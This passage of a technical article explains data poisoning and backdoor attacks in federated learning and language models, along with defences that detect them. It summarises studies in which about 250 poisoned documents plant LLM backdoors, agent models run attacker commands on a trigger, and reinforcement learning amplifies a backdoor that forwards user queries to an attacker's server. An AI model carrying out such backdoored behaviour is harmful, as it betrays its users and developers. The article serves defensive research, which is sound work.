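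Such natural activation can also lower the model's accuracy on clean data, because some ordinary test images will have the feature and the model may misclassify them. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this loss by training an image generator to find a variation within each class, such as background colour, that is easy to detect but has little to do with the class. They then relabelled the images that showed it most strongly. When they relabelled 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images outside the target class, about 225 photographs, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attacker uses the same generator to add the feature to new images, which in these tests required knowing each image's true class.

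### Poisoned documents in language models

Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of public text, including personal websites and blogs, so anyone can try to get poisoned documents into the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many documents an attacker would need. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

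The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens (words or parts of words). The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

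Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended training with an increase of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

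The pooled-loss argument makes this less surprising, because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger. Doubling the clean text halves the poison's share, but it also lengthens training, and the model still sees the same number of poisoned documents. By contrast, adding honest clients to a federated round reduces the attacker's share of that round's average. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

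The same pattern appeared in two other settings. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

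These results don't show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial chatbot. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the models trained from scratch hadn't gone through the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing unsafe code. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty may be getting documents into the training data.

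### What later training does to the backdoor

Three studies from 2026 tested what happens when developers continue training a poisoned model. Their results differed widely, partly because the later training affected the planted behaviour in different ways.

In one study, later training on clean data almost completely removed the backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 2% (about 90) of the 4,500 examples in which the model should refuse a harmful request, added a trigger phrase and replaced each refusal with a harmful answer. The backdoor's success rate was above 90%. The models then went through preference training, which uses people's choices between pairs of answers. When the preference data were clean, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

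The backdoor returned when the attacker also poisoned the preference data by swapping the preferred and rejected answers for prompts with the trigger. In the smallest model, an attacker who poisoned only the preference data needed 2% of the pairs to reach 100% success. When the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, 1% of the pairs or fewer achieved almost the same result. Sanderson and colleagues call their attacks label flipping even though they add a trigger to the prompts, another example of how loosely researchers use the term.

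A backdoor can also survive clean later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer through text commands. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the initial training text, and all later training data were clean. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared in the prompt. With a trigger that can occur naturally in file paths, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, though the success rate for a single attempt was lower. Without the trigger, the model almost never produced the command.

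Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about routine maintenance, produced the 92.7% result, while those that imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily replaces a learned way of responding but doesn't correct something the model has learned as a fact.

They also tested a much smaller amount of poison, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish, and their attack was far more successful. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and this one was a single run, but the result is a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour.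 At the higher dose, with file paths as the trigger, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest.

Clean training can even strengthen a backdoor if it rewards the planted behaviour. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, would sometimes forward a user's question to a server run by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models did this on at most 0.2% of prompts. They were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so forwarding the question earned more reward than answering without help. The rate rose to 40–98% on the kinds of prompts used in training and 13–30% on other prompts.

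The effect depended on the amount of poison. When Lai and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on a model fine-tuned with a smaller share of poisoned examples (2%), the behaviour did not increase. Besides poisoned data, the attack requires the attacker to keep its server running and the model to have internet access during training. But the attacker never touches the reward, the training procedure or the updates, which the developer controls.

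## What can a server detect by examining the updates?

A federated server receives a separate update from each client and can compare the updates before combining them, but it can't inspect the training data as a central trainer can. How much the comparison reveals depends on which check the server runs and on whether a backdoor attacker boosts its update.

In this example, nine of the ten sketch clients are honest and send updates of length 1. The tenth is either honest too or one of three attackers. A label flipper sends an update of ordinary length. A backdoor attacker that trains as prescribed sends one of length 1.5, and a backdoor attacker that also boosts its update tenfold sends one of length 15, as in the earlier example. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all ten updates are at right angles to one another.

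| Tenth client | Length of its update | Length after clipping to 1 | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Label flipper | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Backdoor, unboosted | 1.5 | 1 | 22.75 |
| Backdoor, boosted | 15 | 1 | 1,582 |

### Length and distance

Only the boosted update is conspicuously long. A server that clips updates chooses a maximum length $M$ and replaces each update $\Delta_k$ with

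$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)},$$

which shortens long updates to length $M$ and leaves the rest alone. With $M=1$, clipping removes everything the attacker gained by boosting. It takes a third off the unboosted backdoor update and nothing off the label flipper's. It doesn't identify anyone.

Another version, centred clipping, limits how far each update may differ from the previous round's combined update $v$:

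$$v_{\text{new}} = v+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k-v\rVert}\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed. Its designers wanted to stop attackers who coordinate small changes over many rounds, which a check of one round at a time can miss.

Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, measures distance as well as length. The server decides how many attackers, $f$, it wants to withstand, and gives each update the score

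$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $K-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The lowest score wins. With ten clients and $f=1$, each score covers seven neighbours. For updates at right angles, the squared distance is the sum of the squared lengths, so an honest update scores 7 × (1 + 1) = 14.

The boosted update scores more than a hundred times as high. The unboosted update is only moderately suspicious, and an honest client whose unusual data produced an update of length 1.6 would look more suspicious. The label flipper scores the same as an honest client.

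Other rules work on one parameter at a time. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. If the honest values for a parameter range from −0.04 to 0.08, the trimmed mean keeps an attacker's value of −0.03 but drops a boosted value of −0.3.

How well these rules resist label flipping depends on the size of the network. Jebreel and colleagues tested them on handwritten digits spread evenly among the clients, with a network of about 22,000 parameters. Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all resisted the attack even when 40% of the clients flipped labels. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a network of 11 million parameters, all three did worse as the number of attackers grew. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this to the rules' reliance on whole updates, in which the false labels barely show.

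### Similarity between clients

FoolsGold looks for attackers whose updates resemble one another. The server adds up each client's updates over many rounds and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, which is 1 for totals in the same direction, 0 for totals at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It then gives less weight to clients whose totals are very similar. The method assumes that honest clients have varied data and that attackers share a goal.

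FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates resemble each other, so it can't detect a lone attacker, whatever the attack. Several clients that all relabel circles as donuts, or that all train on the same corner mark, should be easier to spot. Boosting doesn't affect the similarity of their updates, because it changes an update's length but not its direction.

The assumption about honest clients often fails. In Jebreel and colleagues' test on evenly distributed digits, the honest updates were so alike that FoolsGold penalised them and let some of the flippers' updates through. The attack succeeded almost every time, although plain averaging resisted it well in the same test. FoolsGold worked on evenly distributed photographs, which vary more. When the photographs were unevenly distributed, FoolsGold performed much worse, because the updates differed in so many ways that the two attacked classes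 no longer stood out.

In FLAME, the server groups the updates by direction and discards those outside the main group. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length and adds random noise to the combined model. Nguyen and colleagues, who designed FLAME, accept that grouping won't catch every backdoor, because an attacker can control both the direction and the length of its update. They intend the grouping to remove only the most damaging updates, and the noise to eliminate any backdoor that remains.

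In the sketch example, FLAME would shorten the boosted update and might discard the unboosted one if enough poisoned data had made its direction differ from the others. It would probably miss the label flipper's update, because the false labels barely change its overall direction.

### Comparison with a trusted update

FLTrust compares the clients with the server instead of with one another. The server keeps a small clean dataset, called the root set, and trains on it in every round to produce its own update, $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values raised to zero:

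$$s_k=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\langle\Delta_k,\Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\Big).$$

The server then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of its own and averages them in proportion to trust:

$$w_t=w_{t-1}+\frac{\sum_k s_k\,\tilde\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k},\qquad \tilde\Delta_k=\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k .$$

Multiplying $\Delta_k$ by ten changes neither $s_k$ nor $\tilde\Delta_k$, so boosting a backdoor update without changing its direction does not change its effect on the shared model.

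Perifanis and Pavlidis reran their sketch attacks with this rule in October 2026. Their root set was 1,000 sketches, 100 from each class, left over from the model's central training. The table gives the average trust scores over 50 rounds. The share of poisoned data is the fraction of the malicious clients' own sketches that were poisoned.

| Attack and share of malicious clients | Poisoned data | Trust: honest | Trust: malicious | Malicious weight: averaging → FLTrust | Attack success: averaging → FLTrust |
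|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 10% | 3% | 0.387 | 0.234 | 9.8% → 6.3% | 0.6% → 0.6% |
| Label flipping, 30% | 21% | 0.413 | 0.227 | 34.3% → 19.0% | 12.6% → 0.8% |
| Label flipping, 50% | 5% | 0.429 | 0.285 | 50.1% → 39.8% | 0.6% → 0.6% |
| Label flipping, 100% | 11% | – | 0.230 | 100% → 100% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Backdoor, 10% | 20% | 0.385 | 0.187 | 9.8% → 5.1% | 0.7% → 0.6% |
| Backdoor, 30% | 20% | 0.419 | 0.219 | 34.3% → 18.2% | 21.9% → 1.8% |
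| Backdoor, 50% | 20% | 0.429 | 0.159 | 50.1% → 26.6% | 31.3% → 4.0% |
| Backdoor, 100% | 20% | – | 0.250 | 100% → 100% | 54.7% → 50.2% |

Label flippers were visible in this check. They scored between 0.23 and 0.29, backdoor clients between 0.16 and 0.25, and honest clients between 0.38 and 0.43.

The scores seem to depend more on how much of a client's data is poisoned than on the type of attack. With 30% of clients malicious, both groups of attackers had poisoned about a fifth of their sketches, and their scores were almost the same. With 50% malicious, the flippers happened to hold few circles, so they had poisoned only 5% of their data, and they scored much higher than the backdoor clients. The pattern did not hold when every client was malicious, since the flippers scored slightly lower despite having less poisoned data. Each configuration was run only once, so small differences mean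 little.

FLTrust gave all ten clients positive scores in every round, so it never excluded one outright. The attackers' scores were positive because most of each attacker's data was clean, and training on clean sketches moves the model in roughly the same direction as the server's own update. Yet the backdoor's success rate fell from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients, and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five.

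The attackers' lower weight explains part of this. When three clients are malicious, their scores add up to about 0.66 and the seven honest clients' to 2.93, so the attackers get 18% of the weight. Plain averaging gave them 34.3% because it weights clients by how much data they hold, which FLTrust ignores, and they held more than average. But their weight only about halved, while their success rate fell to a twelfth of its earlier level. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that equalising the updates' lengths also mattered, since plain averaging includes a malicious update at its full size.

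The number of rounds probably matters too, since a weaker influence on the model needs more rounds to change its answer. With half the clients malicious, FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not remove it, and the success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50.

Clean accuracy didn't drop, and the extra training added about 6% to the running time. But the experiment favoured the defence, because the root set came from the same source as the test sketches and the attackers didn't try to get around the rule. Many servers also have no clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that asking a server to hold such a dataset conflicts with federated learning's purpose of keeping data private.

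### The output rows of the attacked classes

The best evidence that a server can detect label flipping comes from looking only at the attacked classes' rows in the last layer.

In 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues took the difference between each selected client's model and the new shared model, and kept only the parameters in the output row of the class under attack. They collected these rows over about 190 rounds and plotted each one as a point using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate clusters on both CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing. A server that doesn't know which class is under attack can repeat the analysis for every class.

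The clusters were separate even when only 2% of the clients were malicious, which is one client in a system of 50. A single label flipper had no measurable effect in the dog-to-cat attack, so a label flipper can be detectable even when it is too weak to do harm. However, Tolpegin and colleagues tested only evenly distributed data and left attackers who flip only some of their labels to future work. Their method also pools updates from many rounds, so an attacker may take part several times before the pattern appears.

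Jebreel and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic filter in 2022. When the clients' data are fairly similar, it works like this in each round:

1. The server adds up the lengths of the clients' gradients for each output row. It treats the two rows with the largest totals as the classes under attack.
2. It extracts those two rows from every update and sorts the clients into two clusters.
3. It discards the cluster that is smaller or more tightly packed, since attackers who make the same label swap tend to resemble one another.

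When photographs were distributed evenly across clients, the filter removed every attacker and kept every honest client, even with half the clients flipping labels. A variant for very uneven data also worked on digits when each client held only one class. As written, though, the procedure for clients with similar data always discards one of its two clusters, even when no client is attacking.

Jebreel and colleagues left backdoors for later work, but the last-layer calculation suggests that every marked sketch pushes the donut row up and the row of its true class down. Because the marked sketches come from nine classes, the upward pushes accumulate in one row while the downward pushes are spread over nine. An unboosted corner-mark backdoor might therefore be at least as noticeable in the donut row as a label flip. The Southwest Airlines backdoor would look like a small label flip.

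The check in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) should find label flipping more easily than backdoors. The server uses clean data to measure the shared model's accuracy on each class and gives the classes with the lowest accuracy a high risk value. It then tests each client's model the same way and scores it by adding up its class accuracies, each multiplied by that class's risk value. The server includes only the highest-scoring clients in the average. A label-flipping client whose model confuses circles with donuts gets a low score once circles have a high risk value, but a backdoor client can pass because its model can still classify ordinary circles correctly.

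The 2026 review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* also recommends different checks for the two attacks. For label flipping, it suggests removing outliers with the help of a small trusted dataset. For backdoors, it suggests filters that test whether a client's updates are consistent over time. It advises more caution with both checks when the clients' data are uneven.

### Unusual clients and changing attackers

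These checks call for caution because most of them treat an unusual update as a sign of an attack. *GuardFed* (2025) points out that outlier tests rely on honest gradients being similar, and uneven data break that assumption. Li, Chen and colleagues observed this problem in a system of 20 clients, five of which relabelled handwritten 5s as 8s. Existing robust rules worked with even data but failed with uneven data.

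False alarms can be very common. Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, uneven data and one backdoor attacker. FLAME wrongly flagged 34% to 44% of the honest updates.

FLAME's success depended on how the attacker trained. When the attacker used nearly the same settings as the honest clients, FLAME flagged every backdoored update, and the backdoor worked on only 13% of attempts. When the attacker changed its settings more, to make its updates less conspicuous, FLAME flagged at most 39% of them and sometimes none, and the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time. In this experiment, FLAME caught the updates from almost ordinary training and missed most of those from training that departed further from it, which is the opposite of what the federated claim predicts.

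Defences with fixed thresholds are vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Hu and colleagues describe this problem in an earlier defence that amplifies the largest components of each update to expose hidden backdoors. Too much amplification makes honest clients with unusual data look malicious, while too little leaves subtle backdoors undetected. *FAROS* adjusts the amplification in each round, making it stronger when the updates are all alike and weaker when they differ widely.

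In Li and Dai's defense, the server first trains the shared model on a harmless task, using images unlike anything the clients hold. It then checks how well each returned model still performs that task, without comparing updates with one another. Li and Dai had found that planting a second backdoor helps preserve an earlier one with the same target class, so if a returned model still performs the server's task unusually well, the client may have planted a backdoor.

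Another way to reduce false alarms is to have several participants compare their findings. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, studied systems without a central server, where each participant checks the models it receives from its neighbours. A participant whose data come mostly from one class sends updates that favour that class, which can look like a backdoor. The participants checking a model therefore each try to reconstruct the trigger, then compare results. Reconstructions of a real trigger tend to agree, while false alarms produce unrelated patterns. In their tests, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 70% to below 7%.

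Uneven data across clients don't always help the attacker. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, cites one study in which some backdoors became less effective as clients' data grew more different, but warns against generalising from that result. It also reports that some aggregation rules, including centred clipping, can perform much worse under attack when data are uneven.

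### How the defences compare

A large benchmark supports the concern about uneven data. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, with even and uneven data and two training algorithms. Seven of the attacks poison data. One flips labels and the other six are backdoors, some of which also boost or otherwise alter the update. These are the average results for those seven attacks on handwritten digits, combining both algorithms.

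| Defence | Attack success, even data | Attack success, uneven data | Clean accuracy, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84.3% | 69.1% | 89.2% |
| Clipping | 84.5% | 66.7% | 92.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 78.7% | 59.6% | 88.2% |
| Median | 40.3% | 44.5% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 15.9% | 42.4% | 81.2% |
| FoolsGold | 67.2% | 28.6% | 43.6% |
| FLAME | 9.1% | 35.3% | 92.7% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 17.1% | 90.7% |

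Clipping alone barely reduced attack success, as expected if most of the attacks don't need very long updates. Krum and FLAME were among the best defences on even data, but their attack success rates rose sharply on uneven data. FoolsGold's 28.6% attack success rate is of little value because the model it produced got more than half of the ordinary digits wrong. FLTrust was the only rule in the table that kept attack success near or below 20% on both even and uneven data, but it had the advantage of a clean dataset similar to the clients' own.

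Zhang and colleagues also averaged each attack's results over the different defences. A backdoor with a fixed mark, planted through poisoned data alone, succeeded on 73.3% of attempts on digits and 74.2% on photographs. Model replacement, which boosts the update, succeeded less often, at 58.4% and 57.3%, and lowered clean accuracy on digits much more. They attribute its weaker results partly to its many settings, which need adjusting for each dataset.

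Label flipping succeeded on only 26.6% of attempts on digits and 9.1% on photographs. Label flipping usually achieves less than a backdoor even without defences, so these low rates don't show that the defences were better at detecting it. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that backdoors are the attack a server can see and stop.

### Proof that a client trained as told

All these checks test for side effects of an attack. A more direct approach is to make each client prove that its update came from the prescribed training. In the departure test's terms, the client would have to show, without revealing its data, that it holds a dataset $D_k$ for which $\Delta_k=T(w_{t-1},D_k)-w_{t-1}$.

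Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible in principle. With such a proof, one party convinces another that it knows a secret meeting a stated condition, and reveals nothing else about the secret. In federated learning, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The client publishes a commitment to its data, a short code that prevents it from changing the data later but doesn't reveal them.
2. It trains on those data from the current shared model.
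3. It sends its update, along with a proof that the prescribed training on the committed data produces that update.
4. The server checks the proof and rejects the update if the proof is invalid.

This check matches the departure test exactly. A client can't produce a valid proof if it boosts its update, makes extra passes over its data, or changes the learning rate. The label flipper and the backdoor attacker that trained normally on marked sketches both pass, because the false labels and marks are part of the data they committed to. The proof can therefore detect crafted updates but not poisoned data, whether the attacker is planting a backdoor or flipping labels.

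*ZKBoost* (2026) states the guarantee precisely for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the training algorithm generates the model. The guarantee does not cover whether the labels in that dataset are correct.

A commitment made before the first round would also tie the attacker to one dataset, so the attacker could no longer choose new labels each round or keep adjusting its trigger to suit the latest model. But honest clients whose data change, such as phones that learn from new messages, would need permission to update their commitments, and an attacker could use the same permission.

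*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to what a federated server would need. Its proofs fail if the trainer skips or reorders training steps, changes the settings, or uses examples from outside an approved collection. Restricting the examples would help against poisoning only if someone had checked the collection first. The method covers fine-tuning that changes a limited set of parameters, and its guarantee allows for some rounding and approximation.

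The amount of computation is a serious obstacle, because the proof has to account for all the arithmetic in the training. A client in the sketch experiment trains 12,800 weights on about 1,230 sketches. It uses each weight twice per sketch, once to compute the scores and once to compute the gradient, so a single pass takes about 31 million multiplications. For a network of 11 million parameters, the same count gives at least 27 billion. The client, which may be a phone, has to repeat this work in every round.

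*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) requires a weaker proof, which covers a model's outputs and loss on test data but not how the client trained it. Generating even this proof takes time, so clients start their next pass over the data before it is finished. *SoK: When FL Clients Cannot Train* (2026) reviews systems in which small devices hand their training over to another computer, and finds that several of them assume, without checking, that the other computer does the work correctly.

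### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server can't run any check that requires inspecting them individually. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) notes that secure aggregation also doesn't verify that clients computed their updates correctly.

The sum can still reveal a crude attack. In the sketch example, ten honest updates at right angles to one another have a sum of length √10, or about 3.16. That length stays the same if the label flipper's update replaces one of them, rises to only 3.35 if the unboosted backdoor update does, and rises to 15.3 if the boosted update does. In the last case, the server would know that somebody had sent a very large update, but not who.

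Cryptography can restore some of the lost checks. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. The individual updates stay private while FLAME filters and clips them.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs instead. Clients commit to their updates, and the proofs show that the system correctly calculated each hidden update's length and its similarity to a reference model. They also show that the published result is the true average of the selected updates, without revealing how many were selected. A server could use such proofs to exclude a boosted update without seeing it. The proofs don't cover how a client produced its update, so a client that flipped its labels or trained on marked sketches would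 face the same length and similarity tests as any other client.

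## What can be detected in the training data and in the finished model?

A successful label flip ruins the model's answers on one class of ordinary inputs, so a tester who scores each class separately can hardly miss it. When every client in the sketch experiment relabelled its circles, the model classified 97.8% of the test circles as donuts. Circles made up a tenth of the test set, so these errors should lower overall accuracy by 0.1 × 97.8 ≈ 9.8 points. It fell by 9.7 points. A fall of that size could have many causes, but the per-class results show that the model classifies circles as donuts, which identifies the two labels the attacker swapped.

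Partial flipping of a rare class is harder to see. If a class makes up 1% of the test set and the attack changes the model's answer on a fifth of it, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which could easily be ordinary variation between training runs. Accuracy on the class itself falls by 20 points, but measuring that drop reliably takes many examples. Suppose the test set contains 20 inputs from each of ten rare classes, and a clean model gets 3% of them wrong. In any one class, two or more errors will occur by chance about 12% of the time. A tester who treated two or more errors in a class as a warning would raise a false alarm on about 72% of clean models.

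A backdoor leaves overall and per-class accuracy on clean test data almost unchanged, because those data don't contain the trigger. The label-only attack FLIP is a partial exception. Per-class testing might show a problem with the truck class, but it wouldn't reveal the trigger.

Checking whether a model's ordinary mistakes lean towards the attacker's class does not reliably reveal a backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that this check consistently failed on one of their infected models, a traffic-sign classifier. They concluded that a tester has to look for the trigger itself.

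### Searching for the trigger

Their method relies on the fact that a backdoor is a shortcut. Turning a drawing of a star into something the model calls a cloud normally takes many changed pixels. If the model contains the sketch attacker's backdoor, turning any drawing into a "donut" takes at most 32, because the corner mark does it. The tester doesn't know the mark, but can search for the smallest change that works:

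1. Pick a class $t$ and look for one small pattern that makes the model assign every test image to $t$. Let $m$ be a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and let $\Delta$ be the colours to paint there. The search adjusts both to minimise

$$\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

   where $f$ is the model and $L$ its loss. The first term rewards patterns that produce the answer $t$, and the second penalises large ones.

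2. Repeat the search for every class, which gives one candidate trigger per class.
3. Compare the candidates' sizes. If one is far smaller than the others, its class is probably the attacker's target, and the candidate is an approximation of the trigger.

Write $\delta_i$ for the size of the smallest pattern that sends all images to class $i$, and $|T|$ for the size of the real trigger. The test works when

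$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_i .$$

If the nine other sketch classes needed between 200 and 400 pixels, a 30-pixel candidate for the donut class would stand out. The search finds the smallest pattern that works, so it may look slightly different from the attacker's.

The tester needs the model, some correctly labelled inputs and enough computing power, but not the training data. The method also assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images from every class, and that most classes have no backdoor. Attackers can violate each of these assumptions. The wave pattern that Dey and Islam used with FLIP changes 951 of an image's 1,024 pixels, each by at most 6 on a scale of 0 to 255. It is faint, but a test that counts pixels would treat it as enormous. It also aims only at trucks, while step 1 looks for a pattern that works on everything. (*Neural Cleanse* includes a variant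 for backdoors limited to certain classes.)

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* points out that searches of this kind miss triggers that aren't fixed patterns, such as a change in artistic style, which alters different pixels in every image. It proposes searching the network's internal features instead, where inputs with the same trigger lie on a common plane. This worked against seven attacks on four datasets. The Southwest Airlines backdoor responds to real photographs of a certain kind of airplane, so the tester has no mark to reconstruct.

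### Recovering triggers from language models

The same search is much harder in text. An image search can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the answer moves in the right direction, but words have no in-between values. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs (2025)* adds that some words push a model towards an answer for legitimate reasons, as "awful" does in a classifier of film reviews. A search has to exclude these words or it will report them as triggers.

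In text classifiers, triggers quickly become harder to recover as they get longer. *CSO-LLM (2026)* compared several search methods on two planted triggers. Some older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" well in certain configurations and failed in others. They did far worse than the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *BadLLM-TG (2026)* replaces the search with a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning to write phrases that set off the backdoor. The defender then fine-tunes the victim model on correctly labeled texts that contain those phrases. But the method identifies the attacker's target answer from how poisoned examples behave during training, so the defender needs the training data.

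Chatbots produce free text, so there isn't a short list of classes to try one by one. Malware scanners don't help either, since, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, the hidden behaviour is in the model's weights and not in a malicious program. A Microsoft team found a way to avoid most of the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

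1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the outputs, because leaked poisoned examples all contain the trigger.
3. It cuts these strings into short pieces and puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts. A piece scores well if the model's output changes sharply and becomes more predictable, and if the model pays little attention to the piece while reading the rest of the prompt. Real triggers tend to have all these effects.
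4. It reports the best-scoring pieces as candidate triggers.

The scanner requires no training and no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that had a backdoor for writing insecure code.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, but how much they needed had no clear relation to their size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning (2026)* also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate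 a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly matters. This imprecision makes testing easier, but an ordinary user might also set off the backdoor by accident.

The scanner depends on memorisation, which doesn't always happen. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaked examples in a backdoored model of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation. Their method compares the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match the suspect's, then measure how far the two still differ on new prompts:

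$$s(x)=\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert ,$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model never learns to imitate what the suspect does in response to it.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only directions, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Near misses, which were close to the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor, scored 3.7 above. These near misses matter most in practice, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have prompts on a related topic than the trigger itself. The contrast was weaker for a backdoor that required both a user who worked for the federal government and a question about policy.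 Prompts with that trigger scored 7.0, and near misses scored 3.7. The tester's task was somewhat easier because the researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also requires a clean model to start from.

Triggers based on meaning remain difficult to find even when the tester knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known planted action to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". This worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

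### Letting the clients test the shared model

In federated learning, the server may have no test data, but the clients do. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, use the clients as testers. After each round, the server sends the new shared model to randomly chosen clients, along with the models it accepted in recent rounds. Each client compares the new model with the previous one on its own data. For every class $y$, it calculates two changes:

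- the change in the share of its examples that belong to $y$ and that the model gets wrong;
- the change in the share of its examples that the model wrongly assigns to $y$.

With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per round. Honest training near convergence changes them only slightly, so the client votes to reject the new model if its numbers differ from those of recent rounds by much more than usual. If enough clients vote to reject, the server returns to the previous model.

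The method works under secure aggregation because it never uses individual updates. The server can use it to detect that somebody poisoned the round, but not to identify who. Discarding the round also throws away the honest clients' work.

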